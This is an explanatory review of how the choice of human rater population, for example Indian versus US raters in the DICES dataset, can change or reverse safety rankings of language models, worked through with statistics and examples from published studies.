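# Do safety rankings of language models survive a change of rater population?

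## How raters enter a safety ranking, and when changing them can reverse it

A safety ranking orders language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, by how rarely they give harmful or rule-breaking answers. Most such rankings depend on human judgment, because no instrument can independently settle whether a particular answer about sleeping pills or a religious minority counts as harmful. An automated judge (a language model or classifier that labels answers) now often does most of the labeling, but it stands in for human raters, and its developers commonly check it against the raters' labels.

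A researcher recruits a rater pool to represent a rater population, the wider group whose judgments the result should reflect. That group may be defined by country, age, profession, platform or a similar trait. The pool may not represent the population well. For example, a company might recruit two hundred crowdworkers in the United States and publish a ranking that customers in India then rely on. If Indian raters would have ranked the same models differently, the published ranking holds for only some of its readers.

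Raters differ a good deal over single answers. Whether those differences change the order of the models depends on how the judgments combine.

### From judgments to scores

An item is a single answer, conversation, or pair of answers that a rater judges. In the simplest format, a rater reads one answer and marks it safe or unsafe. The researcher collects several ratings per item, combines them into one label, and reports the share of each model's answers labeled unsafe. The number of ratings per item is called the replication. In red teaming, where testers try to provoke bad answers, the share labeled unsafe is usually called the attack success rate.

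The rule for combining ratings affects how often an answer is labeled unsafe. Suppose 30% of a population would call a certain answer unsafe. If three raters are drawn at random from that population, a majority will call the answer unsafe about 22% of the time, but at least one will do so about 66% of the time. A comparison between rater pools therefore has to use the same rule and the same number of raters per answer for both pools.

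In the second format the rater sees answers from two models and picks the better or safer one, or declares a tie. A model's win rate is the share of its comparisons that it wins, with ties usually counted as half. Win rates have a weakness, which is that they treat all opponents alike: a model that met mostly weak opponents looks stronger than it is. The Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, corrects for this. It gives each model a strength θ and sets

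P(A beats B) = exp(θ_A) / (exp(θ_A) + exp(θ_B)).

Two models of equal strength each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 in strength raises the stronger model's chance to about 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to about 88%. The researcher finds the strengths that make the observed wins and losses most probable, then sorts the models by strength. This order can differ slightly from the order by win rate, because beating a strong opponent raises a model's estimated strength more than beating a weak one. *JP-TL-Bench* (2026), a translation benchmark, notes this about its own scores.

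The formula uses only the differences between strengths, so adding the same number to every θ changes nothing. Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between two anonymous models, fixes the scale by assigning one reference model a set score. The basic formula also doesn't handle ties. According to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025), the site counts a tie as one win and one loss, and a decisive vote as two matches with the same outcome.

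### Comparing two rankings

Once two pools have each produced a ranking, Kendall's τ measures how far the rankings agree. Take every possible pair of models and check whether both rankings put the pair in the same order. Then, if no models are tied,

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / (all pairs).

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for fully reversed ones. Six models make 15 pairs. If only two adjacent models swap places, 14 pairs keep their order and one reverses, so τ = (14 − 1)/15 = 13/15 ≈ 0.867. A second reversed pair lowers τ to 11/15, or about 0.733.

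With six models, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers τ from 1 to 0.867. This is the smallest change possible, although a τ of 0.87 may sound like only a decent correlation. With twenty models there are 190 pairs, and the same swap lowers τ only to 0.989. Because the same τ means different things on leaderboards of different lengths, it is better to read it together with the number of models whose rank changed. τ also doesn't depend on where a swap took place. Swapping first and second lowers it as much as swapping fifth and sixth, though a buyer will care only about the swap at the top.

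Search-engine researchers have long made this comparison, because their benchmarks also depend on people, who mark documents as relevant or not. *Variations in Relevance Judgments* (2025) reports a study in which two new assessors per topic relabelled a standard test collection. The assessors agreed poorly with one another, but the ranking of the search systems stayed stable. A slide from NIST, the American standards institute, gives an average τ of 0.963 between rankings built from different sets of single-judge labels. In *Relevance assessment*, however, Soboroff, Bailey and colleagues found small but consistent changes in system scores and rankings when they compared people who had devised the search topics, task experts who had not, and people who were neither. Agreement between these groups was low.

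This shows that item-level disagreement (the share of items that two pools label differently) and displacement are separate quantities, though none of it concerns safety or language models. Two pools can disagree on a fifth of all answers and still report the same unsafe rate for every model if, for each model, as many labels change from safe to unsafe as from unsafe to safe.

### The part of strictness that can reverse an order

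The condition for a reversal comes out of a short piece of algebra. Write a model's score from a given pool as

score(model, pool) = average + model effect + pool effect + interaction.

The average is over all models and pools. The model effect is how far a model is above or below that average across the pools, and the pool effect is how strict a pool is across the models. The interaction is the remainder, which is the part of a pool's strictness that applies more to one model than to another.

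Subtracting model B's score from model A's within a single pool cancels the average and the pool effect, since both are the same for the two models. This leaves the difference between the model effects plus the difference between the interactions. A pool that is stricter on every model by the same amount therefore raises every unsafe rate without changing the order. The order can be the reverse of the one given by the model effects only if the difference between the interactions has the opposite sign from the difference between the model effects and is larger in size.

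In this invented example, three pools of raters judge the same answers from two models. Each cell gives the share of a model's answers that a pool finds unsafe.

| | Model A | Model B | Safer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool 1 | 10% | 14% | A |
| Pool 2 | 16% | 20% | A |
| Pool 3 | 17% | 15% | B |

Pool 2 is six points stricter than pool 1 on both models, so the order holds. Pool 3 is seven points stricter than pool 1 on model A but only one point stricter on model B. That six-point difference exceeds the four-point gap between the models under pool 1, so the order reverses.

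The same numbers fit the formula. The average across pools 1 and 3 is 14. Model A has an effect of −0.5 and model B has an effect of +0.5, so A is safer by one point overall. The pool effects are −2 and +2, and the interactions are the remaining differences. In pool 3, they add 1.5 points to A and subtract 1.5 from B, a three-point shift that reverses A's one-point lead. In pool 1, they have the opposite signs and widen A's lead to the four points shown in the table.

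Pool 2 is the strictest on average, at 18% against 16% for pool 3 and 12% for pool 1, so someone who looked only at overall strictness would worry about the wrong pool.

Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, gives a condition for reversal that suits real leaderboards. Two neighbouring models swap places when the difference between their score shifts from one rater pool to the other exceeds the gap between their scores. Jha measured these shifts between experts and crowdworkers, for general preference rather than safety, and found a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points. A ranking can therefore survive a change of raters either because the pools treat the models alike or because the models are too far apart for any plausible shift to reorder them. An unchanged order does not by itself show which explanation is correct.

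Interactions can arise even when no pool is biased against a particular model, say for its tone or politics. Suppose 10% of A's answers are so bad that anyone would flag them and another 7% are borderline, while B has 14% bad answers and only 1% borderline. Lenient raters flag only the bad answers and report 10% for A and 14% for B. Stricter raters flag the borderline answers too and report 17% and 15%, which reverses the order. These are the figures for pools 1 and 3. The stricter raters apply the same lower threshold to every answer, but this raises A's rate more than B's because more of A's answers are borderline.

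A common way to correct for strict raters is the many-facet Rasch model, a statistical model from educational testing. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) uses it to study nine language models as raters of hate speech in social media comments. The model gives each rater one severity term, which shifts the odds of a harsher label equally for every comment. The paper then tests separately whether a rater treats particular questions or target groups differently. It scales comments rather than language models, so it produces no safety ranking. Applied to models' answers, the method would put a lenient and a strict rater on one scale. But the raters' raw unsafe rates could still put the models in different orders, for the reason just given, and adjusted and unadjusted scores might rank different models first.

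Uniform strictness doesn't affect which answer a rater prefers in a paired comparison. A rater who finds both answers a little worse than another rater would still has to choose between them. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) extends the Bradley-Terry model so that a rater's age, ethnicity and politics affect the outcome only through the difference between the adjustments for the two models. An adjustment that is the same for both cancels. Apart from their readiness to declare ties, groups can therefore differ only through interaction, meaning that a group's adjustment varies from model to model. This makes paired comparisons sensitive to reversals, but they can't show whether a population finds all the models unacceptable.

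The formula is not peculiar to safety. It comes from generalizability theory, the branch of educational measurement that splits variation in scores by its source. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, a tutorial on simulated scores for learners' writing, draws the same line between components that reorder the things scored and components that only move all scores up or down. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, applies the theory to rankings of language models and derives a consequence that is easy to overlook. As the number of items grows, the reliability of a ranking from one judge approaches

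model variance / (model variance + interaction variance)

and stops there. More items shrink the other sources of error, but the interaction belongs to the judge, and only further judges can average it out. Anand's 350,000 judgments came from automated judges scoring general answer quality, not safety. With a panel of nine judges as the reference, a single judge on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, could never exceed a reliability of 0.60; with six current judges as the reference the ceiling was 0.80. When the judges chose between pairs instead of giving marks, it rose to 0.986.

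It is still unknown whether human raters gain as much from choosing between pairs, but the same algebra applies to them. If a company has one national pool judge ten thousand answers instead of one thousand, it will know that pool's ranking more precisely but won't know any more about another country's.

### What else changes along with the pool

When researchers change the rater pool, they usually change something else too, and changes in the prompts cause the most trouble. In HUMAINE, the study by Petrova and colleagues, more than 23,000 participants in the United States and Britain compared models in conversations on topics they chose. If older participants ask more about health and younger ones more about code, a model that is good on health will do better among older participants, even if both groups would judge any given answer identically. The result may still be useful, since people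 do bring their own questions to a chatbot, but it mixes a difference in use with a difference in judgment.

Instructions can change too. Asking whether an answer is "harmful" is different from asking whether it breaks a written policy, and translation may accidentally shift the threshold. Pay and platform can also differ. In *Cross-replication Reliability*, Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021) had raters in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur label facial expressions in the same videos, using the same platform and template, but average hourly pay was $12, $20 and $14. *Collect, Measure, Repeat* (2023) includes a less controlled case, a word-similarity task whose repetitions span twenty years, with different raters on different platforms. A change in those labels could come from the people, the platform or the passage of time.

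Chance can also reverse a ranking. If the two models in pool 1, with true unsafe rates of 10% and 14%, each give only 100 answers, the standard error of the difference is about 4.6 points, which is more than the gap itself. New samples of answers, judged by the same pool, would put the models in the wrong order roughly one time in six. Large samples help less when models are close together, and the lead at the top can be thin. Huang and colleagues found that removing 0.003% of the votes in Chatbot Arena could change which model came first. They searched for the most damaging votes to remove, so this is a worst case rather than the expected effect of random error, and the votes reflect general preference rather than safety.

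### The same items and a second draw

In a fair test, both pools of raters judge the same items under the same instructions, so differences in scores can't come from one pool having received harder questions or worse answers. Researchers should also match the pools on pay and platform as far as possible, and report any remaining differences.

The results still depend partly on which raters happened to take part. Even two pools from the same country will never agree perfectly, so disagreement between populations should be compared with disagreement within one.

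Wong and colleagues show why with their facial-expression labels. They measure agreement on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. For "awe", agreement between raters in Mexico City and Budapest was only 0.08, but agreement within each city was just 0.12. Dividing the cross-city figure by the geometric mean of the two within-city figures gives 0.69, so most of the disagreement between the cities came from the general difficulty of recognising awe. For "contentment", agreement was 0.45 within Mexico City and 0.64 within Kuala Lumpur, but −0.03 between them, which is no better than chance. This suggests that raters in each city had a fairly consistent idea of contentment, but that the idea differed between the two cities.

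For a ranking of models, the equivalent is to draw a second pool from the first population, have it judge the same items, and compute τ between the two pools' rankings. Suppose that, with six models, τ is 0.867 both between two American pools and between an American and an Indian pool. One pair of neighbouring models has swapped in each case, so switching to Indian raters changed the ranking no more than drawing a second American pool did. If repeated American draws nearly always agree while the Indian pool reverses four pairs (τ = 7/15, or 0.467), that is strong evidence of a real difference between the populations.

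A researcher who cannot afford a second draw can repeatedly split each pool at random into halves, then compare rankings from halves of the same pool with rankings from halves of different pools. Halves give noisier rankings than whole pools, but the added noise is the same in both comparisons. Error bars computed from a single pool show how the ranking might vary among raters like those already recruited, so they cannot replace a comparison with another population. Wong and colleagues point out that resampling methods of this kind assume a fixed rater population.

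The data requirements are modest, but public data sets often don't meet them. Jha considered four collections of preference judgments for comparing rater pools and had to discard two. In PRISM, each conversation has a single participant, so no two people rate the same item. HelpSteer2 contains only combined scores, with no record of who gave which rating.

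## The same chatbot conversations rated in India and the United States

A team at Google ran something close to this fair test. In *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data*, Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2023) asked raters in India and the United States to label the same 990 conversations on the same template, then repeated the exercise four months later with mostly new raters. The study measured safety but did not rank models, because all the conversations came from one chatbot.

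The conversations came from a set of about 8,000 that Google had collected for its LaMDA language model. Human testers had tried to provoke the chatbot into an unsafe reply. Raters answered 24 safety questions about the chatbot's final reply in each conversation, covering harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation and politics. They could answer "safe", "unsafe" or "unsure" to each question. About 40 people rated each conversation in each round, while most labeling projects use three to five.

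Each round had 96 raters, drawn from two recruitment pools on different platforms. The published results come from the second round. In that round, the larger pool supplied 40 raters in India and 32 in the United States, and the smaller pool supplied 12 in each country.

### How far apart two raters are

Aroyo and colleagues measured disagreement with the Hamming distance, which counts the positions at which two strings of equal length differ. They turned each answer into three digits, one per possible response, with a 1 for the response chosen and a 0 for the other two. A rater's 24 answers about a conversation form a string of 72 digits. The published distances are far below 1, so they must be shares of the 72 positions. Two raters who differ on a single question differ at two positions, which gives a distance of 2/72, or about 0.028. Multiplying a published distance by 36 therefore gives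 the number of questions on which an average pair of raters differed.

| Raters | Average distance | Questions out of 24 answered differently |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.0297 | 1.1 |
| India | 0.0644 | 2.3 |
| United States, larger pool | 0.0183 | 0.7 |
| United States, smaller pool | 0.0433 | 1.6 |
| India, larger pool | 0.0454 | 1.6 |
| India, smaller pool | 0.0817 | 2.9 |
| All raters | 0.0465 | 1.7 |

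Two Americans typically disagreed on about one question in every 24, and two Indians on more than two in every 24. The recruitment pool seems to matter about as much as the country, since Americans from the smaller pool were nearly as far apart as Indians from the larger one. The paper's abstract lists annotation platforms among the significant differences, but its results section describes the difference between the two pools as not statistically significant. With only 24 people in the smaller pool, a test could easily miss a real difference, so this null result isn't evidence that platforms are interchangeable. The largest distance in the study, 0.1226 for Indian men in the smaller pool, comes from fewer than twelve people, so one or two erratic raters could account for much of it.

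A small distance within a group means that its members agree, whether they are strict or lenient. But the distance also depends on how strict they are. If raters flag questions at random, two who each flag 2% of questions will differ on about 0.9 of the 24, and two who each flag 5% will differ on about 2.3. Indian raters might therefore seem to agree less than Americans do merely because they flag more questions, if they do. The paper doesn't give unsafe rates by country, which a comparison of models would need.

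The vote was nearly even for about a quarter of the conversations, with 15 to 25 raters on each side. A panel of three to five raters would hide this, and its majority label would depend heavily on which raters it included.

### Raters who contradicted themselves

Nineteen people took part in both rounds, so Aroyo and colleagues could compare each person's answers four months apart. Eleven contradicted themselves at least ten times, and the highest count was 3,199.

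These counts don't show how many answers each rater repeated, so ten contradictions may be very few. An average rater judged about 410 conversations per round and gave more than 10,000 answers, including the extra question on whether the conversation made sense. But 3,199 contradictions is a lot, because even a rater who judged all 990 conversations in both rounds would have repeated only 24,750 answers and changed about 13% of them.

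Random changes of mind mostly cancel out over 40 raters but not over three, and they inflate any measure that compares raters pair by pair, such as the Hamming distance. The data from returning raters can't show whether Indian and American raters were equally unstable. Thirteen of those who returned lived in the United States and six in India, and all six came from the smaller pool. Nobody returned from the study's largest group, the Indian raters in the larger pool.

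### The DICES data set

The same group then published the ratings for others to use in *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023). DICES (Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety) has two parts. DICES-990 combines both rounds of the earlier study. Its 173 raters, 93 in India and 80 in the United States, gave each conversation 60 to 70 ratings, but each rater saw only some of the conversations. DICES-350 contains 350 further conversations from the same corpus, and 123 raters, all in the United States, judged every conversation on 16 questions. Other researchers have since reanalysed DICES alongside other data sets and compared GPT-4's labels with those of the DICES raters.

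Every rater in DICES-350 judged every conversation. The researchers also crossed three age groups with four ethnic groups, aiming for an equal number of raters, about ten, in each of the twelve combinations, but recruitment fell short. *GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) reports that the 104 raters left after quality checks included twelve Asian millennials and two White millennials.

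A rater's overall verdict on a conversation is "unsafe" if they answered "yes, unsafe" to any question. This rule makes the verdict sensitive to mistakes. A rater who answers each question wrongly 2% of the time would rate a harmless reply unsafe about 28% of the time with 16 questions, and about 38% of the time with the 24 questions of DICES-990. So unsafe rates from the two collections are not directly comparable, even if the raters were identical.

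### Whom the quality check removed

The researchers removed 19 of the 123 raters in DICES-350 for low-quality work. The counts before and after show who left.

| Group | Recruited | Kept | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 62 | 57 | 8% |
| Men | 61 | 47 | 23% |
| Gen Z | 56 | 49 | 13% |
| Millennial | 36 | 28 | 22% |
| Gen X and older | 31 | 27 | 13% |
| Black | 29 | 23 | 21% |
| White | 30 | 25 | 17% |
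| Asian | 26 | 21 | 19% |
| Multiracial | 16 | 13 | 19% |
| Latine | 22 | 22 | 0% |

Men left at almost three times the rate of women, so a pool that began with equal numbers of men and women ended with 57 women and 47 men. If the 19 raters who left had been picked at random, a split this lopsided would occur only about 3% of the time.

Whether removing raters is a problem depends on why they were removed. The DICES paper mentions raters who worked suspiciously fast and raters who gave every conversation the same label, and few people would defend keeping them. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023), a preprint on the same data, adds raters who "disagreed with other raters at an anomalously high rate", which will include people who sincerely hold a minority view.

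Such a filter could reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose 15 raters in 100 consider jokes about religion unsafe and the rest don't, and that 10% of model A's answers contain such a joke while none of model B's do. Those 15 raters add 1.5 points to A's average unsafe rate. If B is rated safer by one point, and the filter removes all 15 for disagreeing too often, A is then rated safer by half a point. The remaining pool still has the right mix of ages and nationalities, but it no longer includes anyone who considers these jokes unsafe.

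Aroyo and colleagues inspected each suspicious rater's answers by hand before removing anyone, which may have spared sincere dissenters. They don't report how many raters each criterion caught, and they acknowledge that telling sincere disagreement from noise needs more work. The data set has 43,050 rows, which equals 350 conversations times all 123 raters, so the removed raters' answers appear to be in the release. That would let anyone who uses DICES compute a result with and without them.

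### One reply, judged by 96 people

*Intersectionality in AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2024), the published version of that preprint, begins with a short exchange from DICES-350. A user suggests looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot replies cheerfully that it will be there when the user returns. Of the 104 raters, 61 called the reply unsafe, 35 called it safe, and eight were unsure.

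Nine of 25 White raters (36%) and 16 of 23 Black raters (70%) called the reply unsafe. If a company took the majority of five ratings, it would label the reply unsafe about 25% of the time with raters from a population that splits like the White group, and about 83% of the time with raters from one that splits like the Black group. In a large pool made up of only these two groups, most raters would call the reply unsafe once Black raters exceeded roughly 42% of the pool.

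The preprint suggests that generations of racist violence have made Black Americans more alert to the reference, which is plausible. But the researchers chose this conversation as an illustration, and with groups of 23 and 25 people, chance alone could produce an equally wide gap in a few of the 350 conversations. The reply also has little effect on a model's total, since relabeling one answer in 350 changes its unsafe rate by 0.3 percentage points.

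### Age, gender and ethnicity together

To see whether such gaps persist across conversations, Homan and colleagues fitted a multilevel model to 101,286 overall ratings of all 1,340 conversations by about 250 raters. A multilevel model gives each conversation and each rater a separate baseline, so that one harsh rater or one dreadful reply doesn't pass for a group difference. It then adds effects for age, gender, ethnicity, education and round of data collection. In simplified form,

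P(unsafe) = Φ(conversation + rater + group effects − 1.36),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and 1.36 is the estimated threshold for an "unsafe" verdict. The group effects include interactions, which are extra terms for combinations such as being both South Asian and a woman.

For a college-educated White man of average age and strictness, judging an average conversation in the first round, every term except the threshold is zero, so his chance of calling the reply unsafe is Φ(−1.36), or 9%. The published coefficients imply the following chances for otherwise similar raters.

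| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| White | 9% | 12% |
| East Asian | 9% | 3% |
| South Asian | 13% | 33% |

Being a woman raises the sum inside Φ by 0.70 among South Asian raters and lowers it by 0.58 among East Asian raters. If the effects of ethnicity and gender were additive, it would raise the sum by 0.20 in every row. A study that reported gender alone would average these opposite shifts into a small difference. The evidence for an interaction is stronger for East Asian women, whose interaction term has a 95% interval from −1.46 to −0.13. The interval for South Asian women, −0.07 to 1.08, just includes zero.

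The South Asian rows are the closest this analysis comes to a result for India, because the researchers dropped country as a separate variable. Their South Asian category contains 92 Indian and five American raters, so nationality and ethnicity are almost impossible to separate. They also note that South Asian women differed most from other raters on conversations where the women may have lacked the cultural context. The labels don't show whether an Indian rater missed an American reference or recognised it and judged it differently.

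Age had a clear effect of its own, with younger raters flagging more. For the White man in the example, the coefficients imply about a 16% chance of flagging if he belongs to Gen Z and 6% if he belongs to Gen X or an older generation. (A passage in the paper's results section reverses the direction of the age effect, but the coefficients and the discussion both have younger raters flagging more.) The evidence is much weaker for a finding stressed in the abstract, that Indigenous raters with no more than a high school education were far more likely to flag content. The study had only ten Indigenous raters in all, and the interval for the estimate includes the possibility of no effect.

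Individual raters differed more than most groups did. According to the preprint's tables, after the model accounts for all the demographic traits and their interactions, raters still vary with a standard deviation of about 0.8 on the scale inside Φ, four times the gap between White men and White women. Homan and colleagues acknowledge that adding the interactions left the model's predictive power roughly unchanged. Matching a panel to a population's demographics therefore removes only part of the variation between panels, and a small panel that matches exactly can still be unusually harsh.

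Prabhakaran and colleagues checked for group differences in DICES-350 by another method. They divided the agreement within a group by its agreement with everyone else, so a value above 1 means the group's members agreed with one another more than with outsiders. They then shuffled the demographic profiles among the raters many times to see how often a random group looked equally distinctive. Neither age nor gender was significant alone. White men had the highest value, 1.26, and it was the only one still significant after a correction for the number of tests. The nine white men chose "safe" nearly three times as often as "unsafe". Asian women scored 0.54, which means they agreed with outsiders more than with one another, so an average for that group describes few of its members.

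The two analyses measure different things about age, so their results don't necessarily conflict. Younger raters can be somewhat stricter on average and still disagree among themselves as much as they disagree with older raters. The multilevel analysis also included the Indian raters and the other 990 conversations.

### One chatbot and no ranking

Homan and colleagues list among their limitations that they "only explored one conversational agent". A study of one model can't separate the effect of the rater pool from the interaction between pool and model, so it can't show whether a different pool would change a ranking. South Asian women may be stricter than White men towards every chatbot, or they may object to something that this chatbot did unusually often. The same uncertainty applies to Google's safety experts, who also labeled the DICES-350 conversations. For 30% of the conversations,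 the experts said unsafe and the crowd's majority said safe, while the reverse happened for only 4%.

The content of the conversations gives some hints about whether a stricter group would be equally strict with every chatbot. Experts graded many of the conversations by degree of harm. In the preprint's estimates, White raters were 11 percentage points more likely to call a reply unsafe in extreme conversations than in benign ones, while Indigenous raters were 33 points more likely, rising from 20% to 53%. This greater sensitivity needn't reverse a ranking, because if both groups find extreme replies worse than benign ones, a chatbot that swaps benign replies for extreme ones looks worse to both. A ranking can reverse more easily if groups disagree about which kind of reply is worse. The lynching exchange may be such a case, because 67% of the raters from Gen X and older called it unsafe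 against 55% of Gen Z, the opposite of the general pattern by age. If this held for racial history in general, which one reply can't establish, older raters would judge a chatbot that failed mainly on that topic more harshly than younger raters would, and the reverse would be true of a chatbot that failed on other topics.

Researchers who want to compare two models using DICES have had to simulate them. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) used labels drawn from the real raters as one model's output, then randomly changed a fraction of the responses to create a second, worse model. These models predict safety labels rather than write replies for people to judge, but the simulation shows how easily one can overstate the evidence. With 5,000 ratings and 30% of responses changed, the p-value for the difference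 in accuracy was 0.019 when each conversation drew its own sample of raters. It rose to 0.045 when the same raters judged every conversation, as they did in DICES-350. On another measure, the best number of ratings per conversation rose from 40 to 100. In earlier simulations, reported in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), even 1,000 items needed at least 25 raters each on one common error measure.

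In a direct test, the same Indian and American raters would judge several chatbots' replies to the same prompts. Each reply would need far more than three to five raters.

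## How much culture explains, and benchmarks built country by country

DICES covers two countries and a single chatbot. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, looked for data that would allow a wider comparison. They found 1,062 candidate records by following citations from well-known safety data sets and searching the main conferences on language processing, machine learning, computer vision and fairness. Only eight data sets reported both the raters' demographics and where they came from.

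Four of the eight contain output from AI systems. DICES-990 and PRISM consist of chatbot conversations. PRISM's raters were born in 69 countries and rated chatbots they had talked to themselves. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) introduced DIVE, which consists of generated images. Its raters lived in Britain or the United States but were born in 50 countries. For *CulturalFrames* (2025), raters from ten countries judged, among other things, whether generated images were stereotypical.

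The remaining four contain no AI output. In D3, CREHate and NLPositionality, people rated texts for offensiveness or hate speech. In Severity, people rated how upsetting they found 66 kinds of harmful content.

### Cultural zones and the test for their effect

Saakyan and colleagues grouped the raters' countries into the cultural zones that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel drew from the World Values Survey. Two scales account for more than 70% of the variation between countries in that survey. One runs from traditional values (religion, deference to authority, national pride) to secular ones. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values such as tolerance of minorities and a say in political decisions. Countries in a zone have similar values and histories but need not be neighbours. The Philippines,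 for instance, belongs to the Latin American zone.

The researchers preferred to assign raters to zones by country of birth or longest residence, since a recent immigrant may not yet share the values of a new country. They then fitted a multilevel regression to each data set, with a separate baseline for every rater and every item, as Homan and colleagues did on DICES. They added terms for either the rater's age, gender and ethnicity or the rater's zone, and measured how much the variance of the rater baselines fell. That reduction is the share of the variance between raters that demographics or culture explains.

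Extra terms never make a regression's fit worse, so the researchers needed to check whether the improvement was more than luck. The likelihood-ratio test takes the logarithm of the probability that each version of the regression gives to the observed ratings, and doubles the difference. In PRISM, adding the zones raised this logarithm from −29,743.9 to −29,733.3, so the test statistic is about 21. The eight zones add seven terms to the regression, because one zone serves as the baseline. If those seven terms had no real effect, an improvement at least this large would occur only about three times in a thousand.

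Zones and demographics each passed the test in six of the eight data sets, though not the same six. Across all eight, demographics explained an average of 5.25% of the variance between raters, and zones explained 5.08%. Adding zones to a regression that already included demographics improved the fit in six data sets.

These shares are small. Reducing a variance by 5% narrows the typical spread between raters by only 2.5%. In PRISM, where zones explained 1.4% of the variance, accounting for them reduced the standard deviation of raters' general strictness from 11.8 to 11.7 points on a 100-point scale. Most of the disagreement between raters is between people from the same zone.

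The average for zones also depends heavily on *CulturalFrames*, where zones explained 18.4%. Without it, the average falls to 3.2%. In *CulturalFrames*, each country's raters judged their own set of images, so if the image generators stereotyped some countries more than others, the regression would attribute part of that difference to the raters.

Homan and colleagues dropped the country variable from their analysis of DICES. Saakyan and colleagues put it back and found that it improved the fit even with ethnicity already in the model. But raters' nationality and ethnicity overlap, so the regression can barely separate their effects.

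### Where the 10% comes from

A small average effect can still matter for particular items. To find such items, Saakyan and colleagues divided the Inglehart-Welzel map into four quadrants, according to whether a country's values are more traditional or secular and whether they lean towards survival or self-expression. They then looked for items that most people in exactly one quadrant would call unsafe.

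For each item and quadrant, they estimated H, the probability that a majority of that quadrant's population would find the item unsafe. They started from the assumption that every unsafe rate between 0 and 100% is equally likely, then updated it with the votes. An item's cultural sensitivity score for a quadrant is

S = H for that quadrant × (1 − H) for each of the other quadrants.

An item counts as culturally sensitive if S exceeds 0.5. A quadrant enters the calculation only if it has at least three votes on the item, and the researchers also tried to exclude quadrants whose raters all shared one gender, age group or ethnicity.

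One of their examples from D3 is a comment attacking the Roman Catholic Church. None of the eight raters from the secular, self-expression quadrant found it offensive, but all five from the traditional, self-expression quadrant did. The votes give H = 0.002 for the first quadrant and H = 0.984 for the second. With only these two quadrants, S is 0.984 × (1 − 0.002), or 0.98.

Across six data sets, the share of culturally sensitive items averaged 10.5% and ranged from 3.0% in Severity to 13.9% in DIVE. The researchers left out PRISM, where each conversation has one rater, and CulturalFrames, where no two countries judged the same images. One of the nine usable items in NLPositionality was culturally sensitive.

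Some of these items probably count as sensitive only by chance. Suppose half the people in each of two quadrants find an item unsafe, and three raters are drawn from each quadrant. The item will count as sensitive whenever the two panels differ by at least two votes, which happens 22% of the time. If the threshold for S is 0.7 instead of 0.5, only a vote of three to none qualifies, and the chance falls to 3%. Saakyan and colleagues tried that threshold on the real data, and the average share of sensitive items fell from 10.5% to 3.4%. In DICES, which has about 50 raters per conversation in only two quadrants, the share fell less, from 13.1% to 7.5%, which makes the DICES figure more trustworthy than the average.

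The 10% is a share of all items, although the paper's conclusion describes it as a share of the unsafe ones. The share of unsafe items is much larger. To train classifiers, the researchers labeled each DICES conversation by whether a majority in each quadrant would probably call it unsafe. By those labels, 223 of 990 conversations were unsafe for India (23%) and 127 for the United States (13%). At least 107 of the 223 were unsafe to the Indian raters only, so an all-American pool would have missed about half of what the Indian raters considered unsafe.

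These counts provide unsafe rates by country, which the original Google study did not report. The Indian raters were clearly stricter. If strictness were the only difference, almost no conversation should be unsafe to the Americans alone, but 23 were. Some of the 23 may be due to chance, but they are the best candidates in DICES for a disagreement about what is unsafe, and not only about how strict to be.

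### From ratings to rankings

None of this yet concerns the order of models, because a zone effect is only a difference in average strictness.

The PRISM regression has separate additive terms for the model that wrote each reply and for its developer. Raters born in the Confucian zone gave harm scores about 7 points higher than raters born in the English-speaking zone (95% interval 1.7 to 12.7), and the regression applies this difference equally to every model. Zone is therefore a pure pool effect in this regression and cannot reverse the order of the models. A test for reversal would add a term for each combination of zone and model, then repeat the likelihood-ratio test. A modest interaction might be enough to reverse the order, because the estimated standard deviation between developers was only 3.3 points.

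The table shows which of the eight data sets could support such a test.

| Data set | What people rated | Average raters per item | Same items across cultures | Generating model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-990 | Chatbot replies | 52 | Yes | One chatbot |
| DIVE | Generated images | 32 | Yes, but unbalanced | Not listed |
| D3 | Texts | 30 | Yes | None |
| CREHate | Texts | 26 | Yes | None |
| NLPositionality | Texts | 18 | Yes, but 97% of raters from one zone | None |
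| Severity | Kinds of harmful content | 742 | Yes | None |
| *CulturalFrames* | Generated images | 3 | No | Recorded |
| PRISM | Chatbot replies | 1 | No | Recorded |

Only PRISM and *CulturalFrames* record which of several models produced an item, and people from different cultures don't judge the same items in either data set. Researchers could still fit the interaction to both, but a significant result might come from differences in the conversations or images instead of the raters. *CulturalFrames* ranks its four image generators separately for each country, and these rankings have the same weakness.

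DIVE comes closest to the data needed to test this, because raters of varied backgrounds judged the same thousand images. *Whose View of Safety?* reports that Black raters agreed more closely with policy-based labels on images involving bias, and that Latino raters disagreed more over explicit images. To find out whether such differences change the image generators' safety ranking, someone would have to match each image to the system that generated it.

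Saakyan and colleagues also tested whether language models could stand in for the missing raters. They trained two small models on the human labels, prompted two others to answer as raters from each quadrant, and compared the results with the human majorities. On D3, the only one of their three test sets with all four quadrants, no model reliably did better than labeling everything unsafe. Larger models might do better. The two benchmarks described next compare several models in several countries, which the eight data sets do not, but both use an automated judge.

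### Pluralis: local hazards in six Asian countries

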